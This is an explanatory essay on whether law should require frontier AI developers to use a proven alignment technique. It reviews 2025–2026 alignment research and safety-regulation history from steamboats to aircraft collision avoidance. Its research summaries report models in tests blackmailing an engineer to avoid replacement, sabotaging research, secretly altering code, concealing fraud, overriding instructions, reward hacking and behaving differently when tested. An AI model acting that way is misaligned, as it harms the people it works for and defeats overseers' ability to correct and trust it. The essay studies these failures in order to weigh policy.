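# Requiring frontier AI developers by law to use a known alignment technique

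## What would it mean to require an alignment technique by law, and is there one to require?

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that its developers intend. An alignment technique is a method for doing this, usually a way of training the system. Governments already require builders to install fire exits and manufacturers to make boilers that do not burst. An alignment mandate would similarly require AI developers by law to use an alignment technique, and a regulator could penalize them or stop their work if they did not.

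The duty would fall on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "frontier" for systems whose capabilities match or slightly exceed the current state of the art, so the models it covers change as the technology advances. Each law on the subject sets its own threshold.

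Developers build a frontier model in stages, and a law could impose duties at any of them. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. This training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using example conversations and reinforcement learning, in which a scoring program rewards better answers. The developer then tests the model, has its own staff use it, often for writing code or AI research, and later releases it to the public. Some testing happens before internal use. For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before employees start using it.

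### One technique, step by step

Several of the leading techniques start from a document and train its contents into the model's weights. OpenAI has a Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behavior. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes one way to do this training. The company used it on its o-series, a line of models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

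OpenAI illustrates the technique with a request for help collecting website payments in a way that the police cannot trace. It starts with a model that has been trained to be helpful but has had no safety training. OpenAI puts the relevant passage of its safety policy before the request, and the model generates its reasoning and an answer. A second model, the reward model, scores the result with access to the policy, and OpenAI discards the low-scoring examples. It then deletes the policy passage from each remaining example, leaving only the request, the reasoning and the answer.

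Training software then adjusts the weights so that, given the request alone, the model assigns a higher probability to each successive word of the approved reasoning and answer. Because the reasoning refers to a policy that is no longer in the prompt, the model gets better at reproducing it by learning the policy's contents. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers more requests, the reward model scores each attempt, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. No person has to write or label the example answers. Earlier methods used written policies only to decide which answers counted as good, and never showed the model the text.

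### Three kinds of rule

A law could regulate a procedure like this in three ways. Under a technique-based rule, the government chooses the method. For example, it might require every frontier developer to train its models on a written specification by the steps above. Under a performance-based rule, the government sets the required result and lets developers choose the method. A developer might have to show that its model takes harmful, unauthorized actions in fewer than one in a thousand runs of an official test. Under a management-based rule, each developer writes its own plan for keeping its models aligned, follows it and documents what it did.

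Whatever their other merits, these rules differ in how much a government must know before it can write them. A management-based rule can go ahead without any proven technique, and a performance-based rule needs a test that people can trust. A technique-based rule needs a known technique, and "known" then has to mean more than that a laboratory has published a promising result. Five conditions seem necessary:

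- The steps can be written down, so that a developer can tell whether it has complied and a court can tell whether it has not.
- Researchers have measured the effect, on the kind of behavior that the law is meant to prevent.
- The technique works on different developers' models, since the law will bind all of them.
- The effect holds as models grow more capable. A statute may stay in force through many generations of models.
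- The cost is known. This is the safety tax: the extra expense, delay or lost capability that a developer bears by using the technique.

### The best published results

Researchers published three serious candidates in the first half of 2026. Two of the teams relied on a kind of test that Anthropic had introduced the year before, called "agentic misalignment". In these tests, a model acts as an agent inside a fictional company. It discovers, for example, that the company plans to replace it and that it can prevent this only by doing something harmful, such as blackmailing an engineer. Models from across the industry sometimes chose the harmful action, and Anthropic concluded that the safety training of the time did not reliably prevent this. Because the designers deliberately ruled out the ethical options, the percentages that follow describe behavior under strong temptation and don't show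 how often models misbehave in ordinary work.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faces a similar temptation and declines it, which lowered the average misalignment rate across the tests only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values while declining, the rate fell to about 3%.

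Their best data, which looked much less like the test, consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice in line with the constitution. Three million tokens of this data (a token is a word or a piece of one) brought the rate to about 1%, which had taken 85 million tokens of imitation test scenarios. To produce the data, Claude drafted each answer, reread the conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrote the answer to fit. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

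In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) moved the teaching to an earlier stage. Between pre-training and fine-tuning on example conversations, they trained models on synthetic documents that discuss a specification and the reasons behind it. A small demonstration explains why the order might matter, since the same examples can teach a model different values depending on which documents it was trained on first. The team gave two copies of a model the same examples of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second took up pro-American positions on politics.

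Li and colleagues ran the serious test on two open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The rate of misaligned actions fell from 68% to 5% on Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% on Qwen3-32B. They also ran a version of deliberative alignment's supervised stage on both models, without the reinforcement learning. That training left the rates at 48% and 14%.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models of 6.9 billion weights on text with varying amounts of discussion about AI. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and extra documents about misbehaving AI raised them. Later training weakened these effects but did not erase them.

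### How far these techniques count as known

The first of the five conditions comes closest to being met. Kutasov and colleagues list the six steps that produce their best dataset, and Li and colleagues have released their code, so a regulator could copy out either procedure. The document that models are taught through the procedure is harder to define. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, generated more than 300,000 queries that set one principle against another, and found thousands of contradictions and ambiguities in model specifications. The wording of a specification also changes the outcome. Li and colleagues compared a list of five rules with the same list plus an explanation of each rule. Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety policies to excuse a harmful act 20% of the time with the list alone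 and 2% of the time with the explanations. A law that required "training on a specification" but left the specification to each company would therefore settle little about how the models behave.

The measured effects are large, but they come from tests, and a developer can improve a test score without improving much else. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios that imitated the tests. Its blackmail rate was near zero, yet in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model trained with the newer methods. Those methods have gaps too. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran new scenarios on models from six developers, including Claude models with the newer training. Some agents secretly changed code, helped conceal fraud or mislabeled data. Others, including several Claude models,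 openly overrode their instructions. Because Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures, their results can't be used to rank the models or predict how often such things happen in practice. The results do show that models with near-zero rates on last year's scenarios can still fail on new ones. A model may also recognize a test and behave differently because of it.

The evidence that any technique transfers between developers is thin. Kutasov and colleagues worked only with Claude models, and they warn that other companies' base models may respond differently and that undocumented implementation details may matter. Li and colleagues provide the best evidence on transfer because they used another developer's models. However, both Qwen models come from one company and are far smaller than frontier systems, and the experimenters belonged to Anthropic or its fellowship program. Deliberative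 alignment had middling results on the Qwen models, although OpenAI had reported that the full method brought its o1 model close to the ceiling on many safety benchmarks. The two findings do not contradict each other, because those benchmarks mostly concerned harmful requests from users rather than an agent's own misconduct. They suggest that a legislature could not assume a technique that worked once will work on another company's model or on another kind of failure.

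The largest gap is in evidence that the methods keep working as models become more capable. Kutasov and colleagues have applied their methods to every released Claude model since Opus 4.5 and have seen improvements, but they ran most of their experiments on small and mid-sized models and say they lack systematic evidence on how scale affects the results. They also do not believe the methods would stop a model from learning to "reward hack" (earn high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring) if its training encouraged this. They write that aligning superintelligent models "is still an unsolved problem." Li and colleagues report a related doubt. On Qwen3-32B, the advantage of their method shrank as they added more example conversations with written-out reasoning, until both approaches scored close to zero and the test could no longer measure a difference between them.

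Events at OpenAI in September 2026 lend some support to the doubt about scale. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company had confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to bring out in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some respects, such as laziness, but fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its own work to users (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Milwaukee Sun). According to the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, internal tests also found more deception than in the model's predecessor. The episode does not isolate the effect of any one technique, but OpenAI had been publishing and refining alignment methods for years and still could not count on its next model being at least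 as well aligned as the last. Testing also caught these problems before release without a law that named a technique.

The published figures on cost are mostly amounts of training text, and these are small. Li and colleagues used 41 million tokens of documents, compared with the trillions used to pre-train a large model, and their method then needed 10 to 60 times fewer example conversations to reach the same result. There is also some evidence that safety training need not make a model less useful, since OpenAI reported that o1 resisted harmful requests better while refusing fewer harmless ones. A regulator would also want to know about costs that token counts don't include. Kutasov and colleagues describe working through many variants of their datasets, which takes time and skilled people. A developer can also lose a whole release if a model fails its alignment tests, as happened with GPT-6.1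 Astra.

No alignment technique from 2025 or 2026 is known in the sense that a technique-based law would need. The best have steps that a drafter could write down and effects that researchers have measured on particular tests. It is not yet clear whether they work across the industry or will keep working.

### Is it too early to legislate?

The best-known argument against moving too soon concerns a different technique, interpretability, which tries to understand a model by examining its internal workings. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hoped for a checkup like an MRI scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power. He thought the practice too undeveloped to mandate, because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do." He proposed that governments require companies to disclose their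 safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and the public could see which of them behaved more responsibly.

Amodei was in effect objecting that inspection failed the first of the five conditions, because nobody could write down the steps. This objection is weaker against the training methods of 2026, whose steps are public. A better objection to those methods is that they may not have the same effect on other companies' models or on stronger ones. Amodei also limited his claim to the stage interpretability had reached at the time, so his argument doesn't rule out a mandate later.

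His own forecasts are part of the case for starting early. He expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, and he thought AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If a dependable technique is found late, there may be little time before every developer needs to use it. A legislature that has not yet defined who is covered, hired inspectors or agreed on tests could easily fail to require it in time.

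Legislators who draft a mandate early may guess wrong about what the technique will look like. If a legislature in 2024 had required developers to train their models on demonstrations of good behavior, by 2026 it would have been enforcing something close to the method that took Claude Sonnet 4 from 22% to 15%, while better ones were available. But much of the preparation does not depend on such a guess. Narayanan and colleagues compared five American proposals for governing AI, from industry, civil society, academia, a state legislature and Congress. The proposals showed no consensus on which techniques reduce risk most effectively, but most of them depended on having people with AI expertise and workable processes and frameworks for managing risk. Narayanan and colleagues favor no particular proposal, but they argue that policymakers can invest in what the proposals share and keep their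 options open on the rest. For an alignment mandate, that would mean hiring evaluators, building tests and deciding which developers the law covers, without yet naming the technique.

Whether such a mandate would work once there was a technique to require is a hypothetical question. The rest of the discussion therefore supposes that someone has found a technique that meets all five conditions, and that governments know it.

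## Would developers need to be forced to use a technique that works?

If developers would use such a technique anyway, a law requiring it would add little. Whether they would depends largely on the safety tax, which is the extra cost or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. Most writers call it the alignment tax. According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax*, the term first appeared in a 2019 talk by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. At one extreme, the tax is zero. At the other, which the LessWrong forum's entry *Alignment tax* calls "Max Tax", aligning the system destroys all its performance, so a developer has to choose between an unaligned system and none. For anything in between, Christiano saw two responses. Developers and governments can be willing to accept the tax, or researchers can lower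 it.

A mandate would make developers accept a technique's alignment tax, meaning the extra expense or lost performance that comes with using it. A mandate matters most when that tax is modest. A technique that improves the product hardly needs a law, and requiring one with a very large tax will meet the strongest resistance.

### When the technique improves the product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback spread through the industry without any law requiring it. In this method, people choose between answers, and the reward model learns from their choices how to score answers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a version in 2017, partly with safety in mind. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model trained without the method that had more than a hundred times as many weights. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT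 later that year, and its main rivals used it for their chatbots.

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) argues that companies already have strong reasons to do alignment work that makes their systems more useful. It advises governments and foundations to support work that mainly reduces the risk of accidents and misuse, which companies are more likely to neglect. The same technique can serve either purpose. OpenAI first used human feedback to make GPT-4 as helpful as possible, and a tester posing as an opponent of AI found that this early version suggested assassinating named leaders of the field. OpenAI then trained the model further to make it less harmful. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI meant to release the early version, but customers had more reason to pay for the first round of training than for the second. So even when a technique makes a system more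 useful, a mandate might catch a careless company that skipped the training to reduce harm, which its customers could not see.

### When the tax is modest

Suppose two developers share a market. Each would earn 50 from its next model before any safety costs, and the technique costs 10. A developer that skips it releases sooner and takes 15 in sales from a rival that uses it. Each model trained without the technique also creates a risk of accidents and scandal, with an expected cost of 8 to each developer, whichever is at fault. The numbers are only illustrative.

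If both developers use the technique, each earns 50 − 10 = 40. If one skips it, that developer earns 50 + 15 − 8 = 57 and the other earns 50 − 10 − 15 − 8 = 17. If both skip it, neither takes sales from the other, but each bears the risk from two models and earns 50 − 16 = 34.

| | B uses the technique | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses the technique** | A 40, B 40 | A 17, B 57 |
| **A skips it** | A 57, B 17 | A 34, B 34 |

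Skipping the technique earns A an extra 17 whatever B does (57 instead of 40 if B uses it, and 34 instead of 17 if B doesn't). B has the same incentive, so both skip it and earn 34 each, when they could have earned 40 each by using it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The public does even worse, because people outside the two companies bear a risk that appears in neither company's accounts.

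An expected penalty above 17 makes using the technique the better choice, whatever the rival does. With a penalty of 18, a developer that skips the technique earns 39 if its rival complies and 16 if it does not, while a developer that uses it earns 40 or 17. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it, so the fine must exceed 34 if a regulator catches half of all violations, and 170 if it catches one in ten. Damages awarded by courts could also make skipping more expensive. When the expected penalty is high enough, both developers use the technique and earn 40 each, 6 more than without the law. A company can therefore sincerely ask the government to require the technique even while skipping it today.

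Companies that compete for years can sometimes escape the dilemma without a law, since each can threaten to skip the technique next time if the other skips it now. This works only if each can see what the other did, which is hard because training happens in private. Each new competitor also adds another company to watch.

### When the tax is large

If the technique costs 30 and the other numbers stay the same, each developer earns 20 when both use it and 34 when both skip it. They no longer face a dilemma that a law could solve, and they have good reason to lobby against the law together. This is true whenever the technique costs more than 16, the harm each developer suffers when both skip it. Enforcement also gets harder, because skipping now gains a developer 37. A regulator that catches half of all violations would need a fine above 74 to deter it.

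Such a mandate could still be right. It would leave the two companies 28 worse off in total, and a legislature should accept that if the mandate spares the public more than 28 in expected harm. But the legislature would have to justify the mandate solely by the harm it prevents to the public, and the companies that know the technology best would all oppose it.

### Why developers might adopt it anyway

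The dilemma depends on how much developers fear an accident. If a developer's expected cost from its own unsafe model were above 25 instead of 8, skipping the technique would lose money even if no law required it and no rival used it. Several researchers believe the true figure is high, at least for the worst accidents.

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student and now head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, made the argument in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). He estimated very roughly a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who worry most about the long-term future. He expected AI to improve gradually and fail in small ways first, and researchers to fix the causes of those failures instead of patching the symptoms. He doubted that competition would push developers to ignore safety,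 since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. He wrote in *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* that people would solve the problems they saw "because nobody wants to build unaligned AI."

Christiano was somewhat less confident. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, also from 2019, he guessed that failures of alignment would make the future about 10% worse in expectation. He too thought that people would mostly avoid building unaligned AI because they don't want it, and that they would do more to avoid it as evidence of danger grew clearer. A proven technique would strengthen this argument, because developers could no longer say that nobody knew how to align AI. But Christiano's optimism went along with a key requirement that alignment be competitive, meaning that an aligned system should perform about as well as an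 unaligned one.

Commercial pressures also encourage developers to use a technique that works. A business that gives an AI agent access to its accounts will pay for one that stays within its instructions. Developers compete for researchers, some of whom care a great deal about safety. A model that deceives its users can damage its developer's reputation. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though no law required it to use a particular technique.

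### What self-interest leaves out

A developer's fear of accidents extends only to the harm it would suffer itself. This can lead to what Guest and colleagues call a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but too dangerous for society to benefit. For example, suppose a release would earn the developer 100, and a serious failure would cost the developer 500 and everyone else 5,000. The developer gains from the release if the chance of failure is below 20%, but society as a whole gains only if it is below about 2%. An alignment technique that cuts the chance from 30% to 10% would lead the developer to release a system it would otherwise have withheld, at an expected net loss to society of 450.

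Shah's argument is therefore strongest for extinction, which no developer would survive, and weaker for a fraud or cyberattack that mostly hurts other people. A badly drafted mandate could also push systems into the valley if it required a partly effective technique without limiting the remaining risk.

A company may also fail to adopt a technique it wants. Christiano attributed a version of this view to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects alignment to be very hard. On this view, a giant, chaotic organization must take many steps to build any advanced AI and extra steps to build a safe one, and it may well get the extra steps wrong.

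Shah's later experience inside a large developer gives this worry some support. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he said that Google's Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once, from following instructions to running fast and speaking many languages. A change meant to improve safety can interfere with any of the others, so the company can make only a few such changes at a time. Shah believes that the companies care about safety, but he advises outsiders to treat them as "apathetic" and spell out exactly what a company should do and why it won't hurt anything else. He said his own team had plenty of ideas and needed more people to put them into practice. A technique with a small alignment tax could therefore wait a long time to be adopted, and a legal deadline would make it a priority.

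### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a revealing test of voluntary restraint. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its models' capabilities advanced faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. Later versions let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of capability without equivalent ones.

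Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with leading it to develop better classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company had put the required safeguards in place by May 2025, alone and at "reasonable costs." Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewriting of the policy, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the work depended on busy people in many departments with other priorities, and that a public goal backed by the leadership got them to cooperate. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic.

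On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and attributes the change to "a collective action problem." Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company also said that its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) attributed the change to competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*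 reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

Anthropic still says it will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor near the frontier has contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them. If one competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily to delay the model.

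Karnofsky thought the old policy was badly designed, partly because a threshold that could halt the company pressured its staff to conclude that models hadn't reached it. He does not believe any frontier company would pause for long because of such a policy. He also denies that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If he is right, those companies may prefer a race even to everyone holding back, and a good example won't persuade them. A large enough penalty could still change their behavior, since it does not depend on their goodwill, but it would be harder to enforce against a rival in another country.

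Critics said Anthropic had broken a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked the company for its honesty but argued that people had relied on the commitment, and that breaking it would make later agreements harder between companies and with governments. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Habryka thought these employees benefited from the promise because it made working at Anthropic socially acceptable to people worried about AI. He still called the old policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it. Ruben Bloom, another critic, had predicted years earlier that "competitive pressures would erode any and perhaps all commitments." Yudkowsky said he had never had any faith in the policy.

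Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause and preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They still worry that other developers will weaken their commitments without publishing the regular risk reports Anthropic added. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation.

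The episode is weaker evidence about a mandate for a proven technique than the headlines suggest. Karnofsky thought that meeting the higher security requirements in time might have meant pausing for years, which is a very large tax. Anthropic kept the safeguards whose burden it had already found manageable. Its record therefore suggests that a leading developer will accept a modest tax voluntarily, at least for a while, but will not promise to accept a large one alone. Outsiders also can't count on the text of a voluntary policy to stay the same, since Anthropic issued three more versions by the end of May 2026.

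Karnofsky also observed that, in the current political climate, governments find it much easier to require what developers already do than what nobody does yet. If so, a mandate would be most likely to pass after the leading companies had adopted the technique and shown that its alignment tax was bearable. The mandate would then make the remaining developers use the technique and keep the leaders from dropping it the first time a rival gained an advantage by not using it.

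## How did engineering safety techniques become law, and did the laws work?

Karnofsky's observation that governments find it easiest to require what companies already do fits much of engineering history. American railroads began buying automatic couplers about five years before Congress required them, and steamboat owners were fitting better pumps and gauges before the federal government had a proper inspection service. This makes the effects of the old laws hard to judge, because accidents were often becoming rarer before a law passed, and an improvement afterwards may partly continue that trend.

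### Two steamboat laws

A steamboat boiler was an iron vessel in which a fire turned water into steam under pressure. It could burst if the pressure rose too high, or if the water fell so low that the fire overheated and weakened the exposed metal. One historian estimated that about 3,270 people died in American steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848.

For years nobody agreed on why boilers exploded. A popular theory was that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded. After the *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis in 1830, killing some 60 people, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to study the problem (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*). Between 1831 and 1836 the Institute's researchers ran experiments, which included blowing up boilers in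 a quarry. They disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure.

According to *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), Congress still hesitated because steamboat owners opposed regulation and legislators doubted that the Constitution let them interfere with private property. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, and Congress passed its first safety law that year. The law required boiler inspections twice a year but gave inspectors no criteria for passing or failing a boiler. An inspector's only income was the $5 the owner paid for each visit. Inspections were often perfunctory and sometimes fraudulent, and even an honest inspector could learn almost nothing by looking at a boiler without testing it under pressure. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly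 because many owners had no money to pay damages.

Seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress tried again in 1852 (*Steamboat Act of 1852*). The new law created a federal inspection service, paid for by the government. Once a year, inspectors filled each boiler with water and pumped it up to one and a half times its working pressure. The working pressure itself could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Every boat needed safety valves, including one in a locked case so the crew could not tamper with it. Boilermakers had to use iron plates stamped to show their quality, and inspectors licensed the engineers and pilots.

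Many western owners supported these changes. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have solved a prisoner's dilemma for them, since owners could no longer undercut each other by hiring unqualified engineers. The government's choice of equipment was sometimes less welcome. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) describes the failure of the Evans patent safety guard, a controversial device that the Treasury introduced under the same law.

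Langlois and colleagues compared explosions with the distance that passengers and crew traveled on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860. They found no effect from the 1838 law, but explosions fell sharply after 1852. From 1853 to 1860, the rate averaged about 60% below a projection of the earlier trend, which estimates what would have happened without the second law.

But the rate had already halved between the early 1830s and the late 1840s, from about 0.019 to 0.009 explosions per million person-miles. Glass water gauges and stronger boiler heads were also spreading just before 1852, as was a new kind of pump that kept feeding water to the boiler while a boat stood at the dock, where most explosions happened. Langlois and colleagues looked for a similar break in the trend at other dates. They found none in 1848 or 1850, and weaker ones in 1854 and 1856. The timing therefore suggests that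 the law reduced explosions, although the pumps could have had a delayed benefit. Langlois and colleagues also suggest that the federal research may have saved more lives than the regulation did.

### A code written by engineers

The steamboat laws did not cover boilers on land. By 1890 American factories, mines and other businesses were using about 100,000 boilers, and the typical pressure had risen from 30 to 80 pounds per square inch since 1850. Engineers founded the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) in 1880, and ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* counts more than 2,000 boiler explosions in the decade that followed. The society issued a code for testing boilers in 1884, but no law required anyone to follow it.

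On 20 March 1905, an old backup boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. It shot through the roof, the building collapsed, and broken gas pipes fed the fire. ASME's *140 Years and Counting* counts 58 dead and 117 injured. (ASME dates the explosion to 10 March, but the City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) and a boiler insurer's report from the following month give the 20th.) Massachusetts set up a five-member Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908. Among other things, they limited pressure in cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch and set requirements for rivets and safety plugs.

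If every state had written its own boiler code, a manufacturer might have needed a different design for each. ASME formed a committee in 1911 and published a model code in 1915. Some manufacturers objected to the pressure limits, and John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer, accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. The states still adopted the code, one after another.

Under the system that grew out of this code, volunteer engineers on ASME's committees write the rules. A legislature then adopts the code "by reference", meaning it passes a short law telling manufacturers and owners to comply with ASME's text. Legislators don't have to understand the technical details, but they give a private society much of the power to decide what the law requires. By 2001 the code ran to more than 16,000 pages, and ASME reports that 49 states and every Canadian province have adopted parts of it.

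An inspector checks the materials and the work while a boiler is being built and watches the pressure test, and the manufacturer then stamps the finished boiler. Other inspectors check it again once it is in use. Many of them work for insurance companies, which have their own reason to be strict because they pay for the damage if a boiler explodes. The Hartford Steam Boiler company was selling inspection together with insurance by the late 1860s, long before most states required either.

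Boiler explosions are now rare. ASME says equipment built to its code has an outstanding safety record, but it does not compare states that adopted the code early with states that adopted it late. Better steel, welding and automatic controls also made boilers safer over the same century, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the code.

### Couplers and brakes

To couple two freight cars in the 1880s, a worker stood between them and guided a metal link into place as they came together. To slow the train, brakemen walked along the roofs and turned a brake wheel on each car. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993) reports that in 1893 one in nine trainmen was injured and one in 115 died.

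The remedies already existed. George Westinghouse had patented an air brake in 1869 and adapted it to long freight trains in about 1887, and Eli Janney had developed a coupler that locked when two cars met. Aldrich explains in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* that railroads began to install both after 1888 because the equipment raised productivity as well as safety. But freight cars traveled over many companies' lines, so a coupler was of little use unless it fit the other companies' couplers. Several states had passed conflicting safety laws. Railroads generally fought regulation through the 1880s because of its cost, but by 1891 nearly everyone involved agreed that something had to be done.

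In March 1893 Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act. It required railroads to use couplers that locked automatically on impact and that workers could release without going between the cars, but it did not name Janney's coupler. Congress left the standard coupler height to the railroads' association, but told the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator, to set one if the association failed to.

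The act fined railroads $100 per violation and gave other railroads and workers reasons to enforce it too. A railroad that had equipped enough of its own cars could refuse cars from other lines that lacked compatible brakes. Employers had often escaped lawsuits by arguing that a worker accepted the danger by staying in the job. The act abolished that defense where the equipment was illegal. The deadline was 1 January 1898, but the commission granted extensions until August 1900.

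In 1893, coupling accidents killed 310 trainmen and injured 8,753. In 1908, they killed 198 and injured 3,116, even though railroads employed over 50% more trainmen. Per thousand trainmen, deaths fell from 1.7 to 0.7 and injuries from 49 to 11. McDonald notes that better reporting of accidents may hide some of the improvement.

Some of that improvement came before the law took effect. According to Aldrich, the death rate from coupling had dropped by nearly a third between about 1889 and 1895, three years before the original deadline. Britain offers a rough comparison: its rate fell only from 0.94 to 0.74 per thousand between 1889 and 1901, while the American rate fell from 1.73 to 0.78. This suggests that the new equipment saved lives, but it does not show how many railroads would have bought it by 1900 without the law.

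### Houses in hurricanes

Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992, destroyed 25,000 homes and put 11 insurance companies out of business, according to The Journalist's Resource. It also revealed that Florida's builders had used inadequate methods for decades. Better methods were available, and northern Australia had strengthened its rules on wind in 1980 after a cyclone devastated Darwin. Houses survive strong winds better when metal connectors tie the roof to the walls and when shutters or tough glass keep the wind from getting inside and pushing the roof off. Florida adopted a strict statewide code for new homes in 2001, which took full effect in 2002.

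Florida's building code has the best evidence of all these mandates, because the same storms hit houses built before and after the change. *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018) used ten years of insurance payments and found that the code cut windstorm losses by up to 72%. It estimated that the code saved $6 for every $1 it added to building costs and paid for itself in about eight years. The same researchers put the reduction in damage at 53% in *Building for Disaster*, a BRINK News article for a general audience.

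These comparisons have to allow for other differences between old and new houses, such as wear on the roof. Florida had also begun to tighten its rules before 2001. *Demonstrating the Intensive Benefit to the Local Implementation* cites a study of Hurricane Charley in 2004 that found 60% fewer claims on homes built after 1996 than on older ones, so some of the benefit came from earlier codes. *Building code economic performance under variable wind risk* found that the Florida code was worth its cost overall, but not when builders used the more expensive option for protecting a house from flying debris.

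Safety rules can also lead people to take more risk. The Cato Institute's *Do Coastal Building Codes Make Stronger Houses* raises the possibility that federal flood-insurance rules do this by making a dangerous stretch of coast seem safe to build on.

### Aircraft on a collision course

After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, engineers began looking for a way to warn pilots of an impending collision. In 1981 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chose the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes how it works. Once a second, a unit on the aircraft sends a radio signal to nearby planes, whose transponders reply with their altitude. The unit calculates how far away each plane is and when it will be closest. It warns the pilot 20 to 48 seconds before a predicted collision.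 If the danger remains 15 to 35 seconds before the collision, it tells the pilot to climb or descend. If both planes carry TCAS, the units coordinate by radio to tell one pilot to climb and the other to descend.

The FAA at first let airlines decide whether to install collision-avoidance equipment. On 31 August 1986, a small private plane hit an Aeroméxico airliner over Cerritos, near Los Angeles, and everyone aboard both aircraft died. Within three weeks, the head of the FAA had abandoned the voluntary approach. "We're going to force the issue," he told reporters (Los Angeles Times, 1986). In 1987, Congress required the equipment on airliners with more than 30 seats. The first commercial units flew in 1990, and more than 4,000 aircraft had them by late 1993, when an extended deadline expired.

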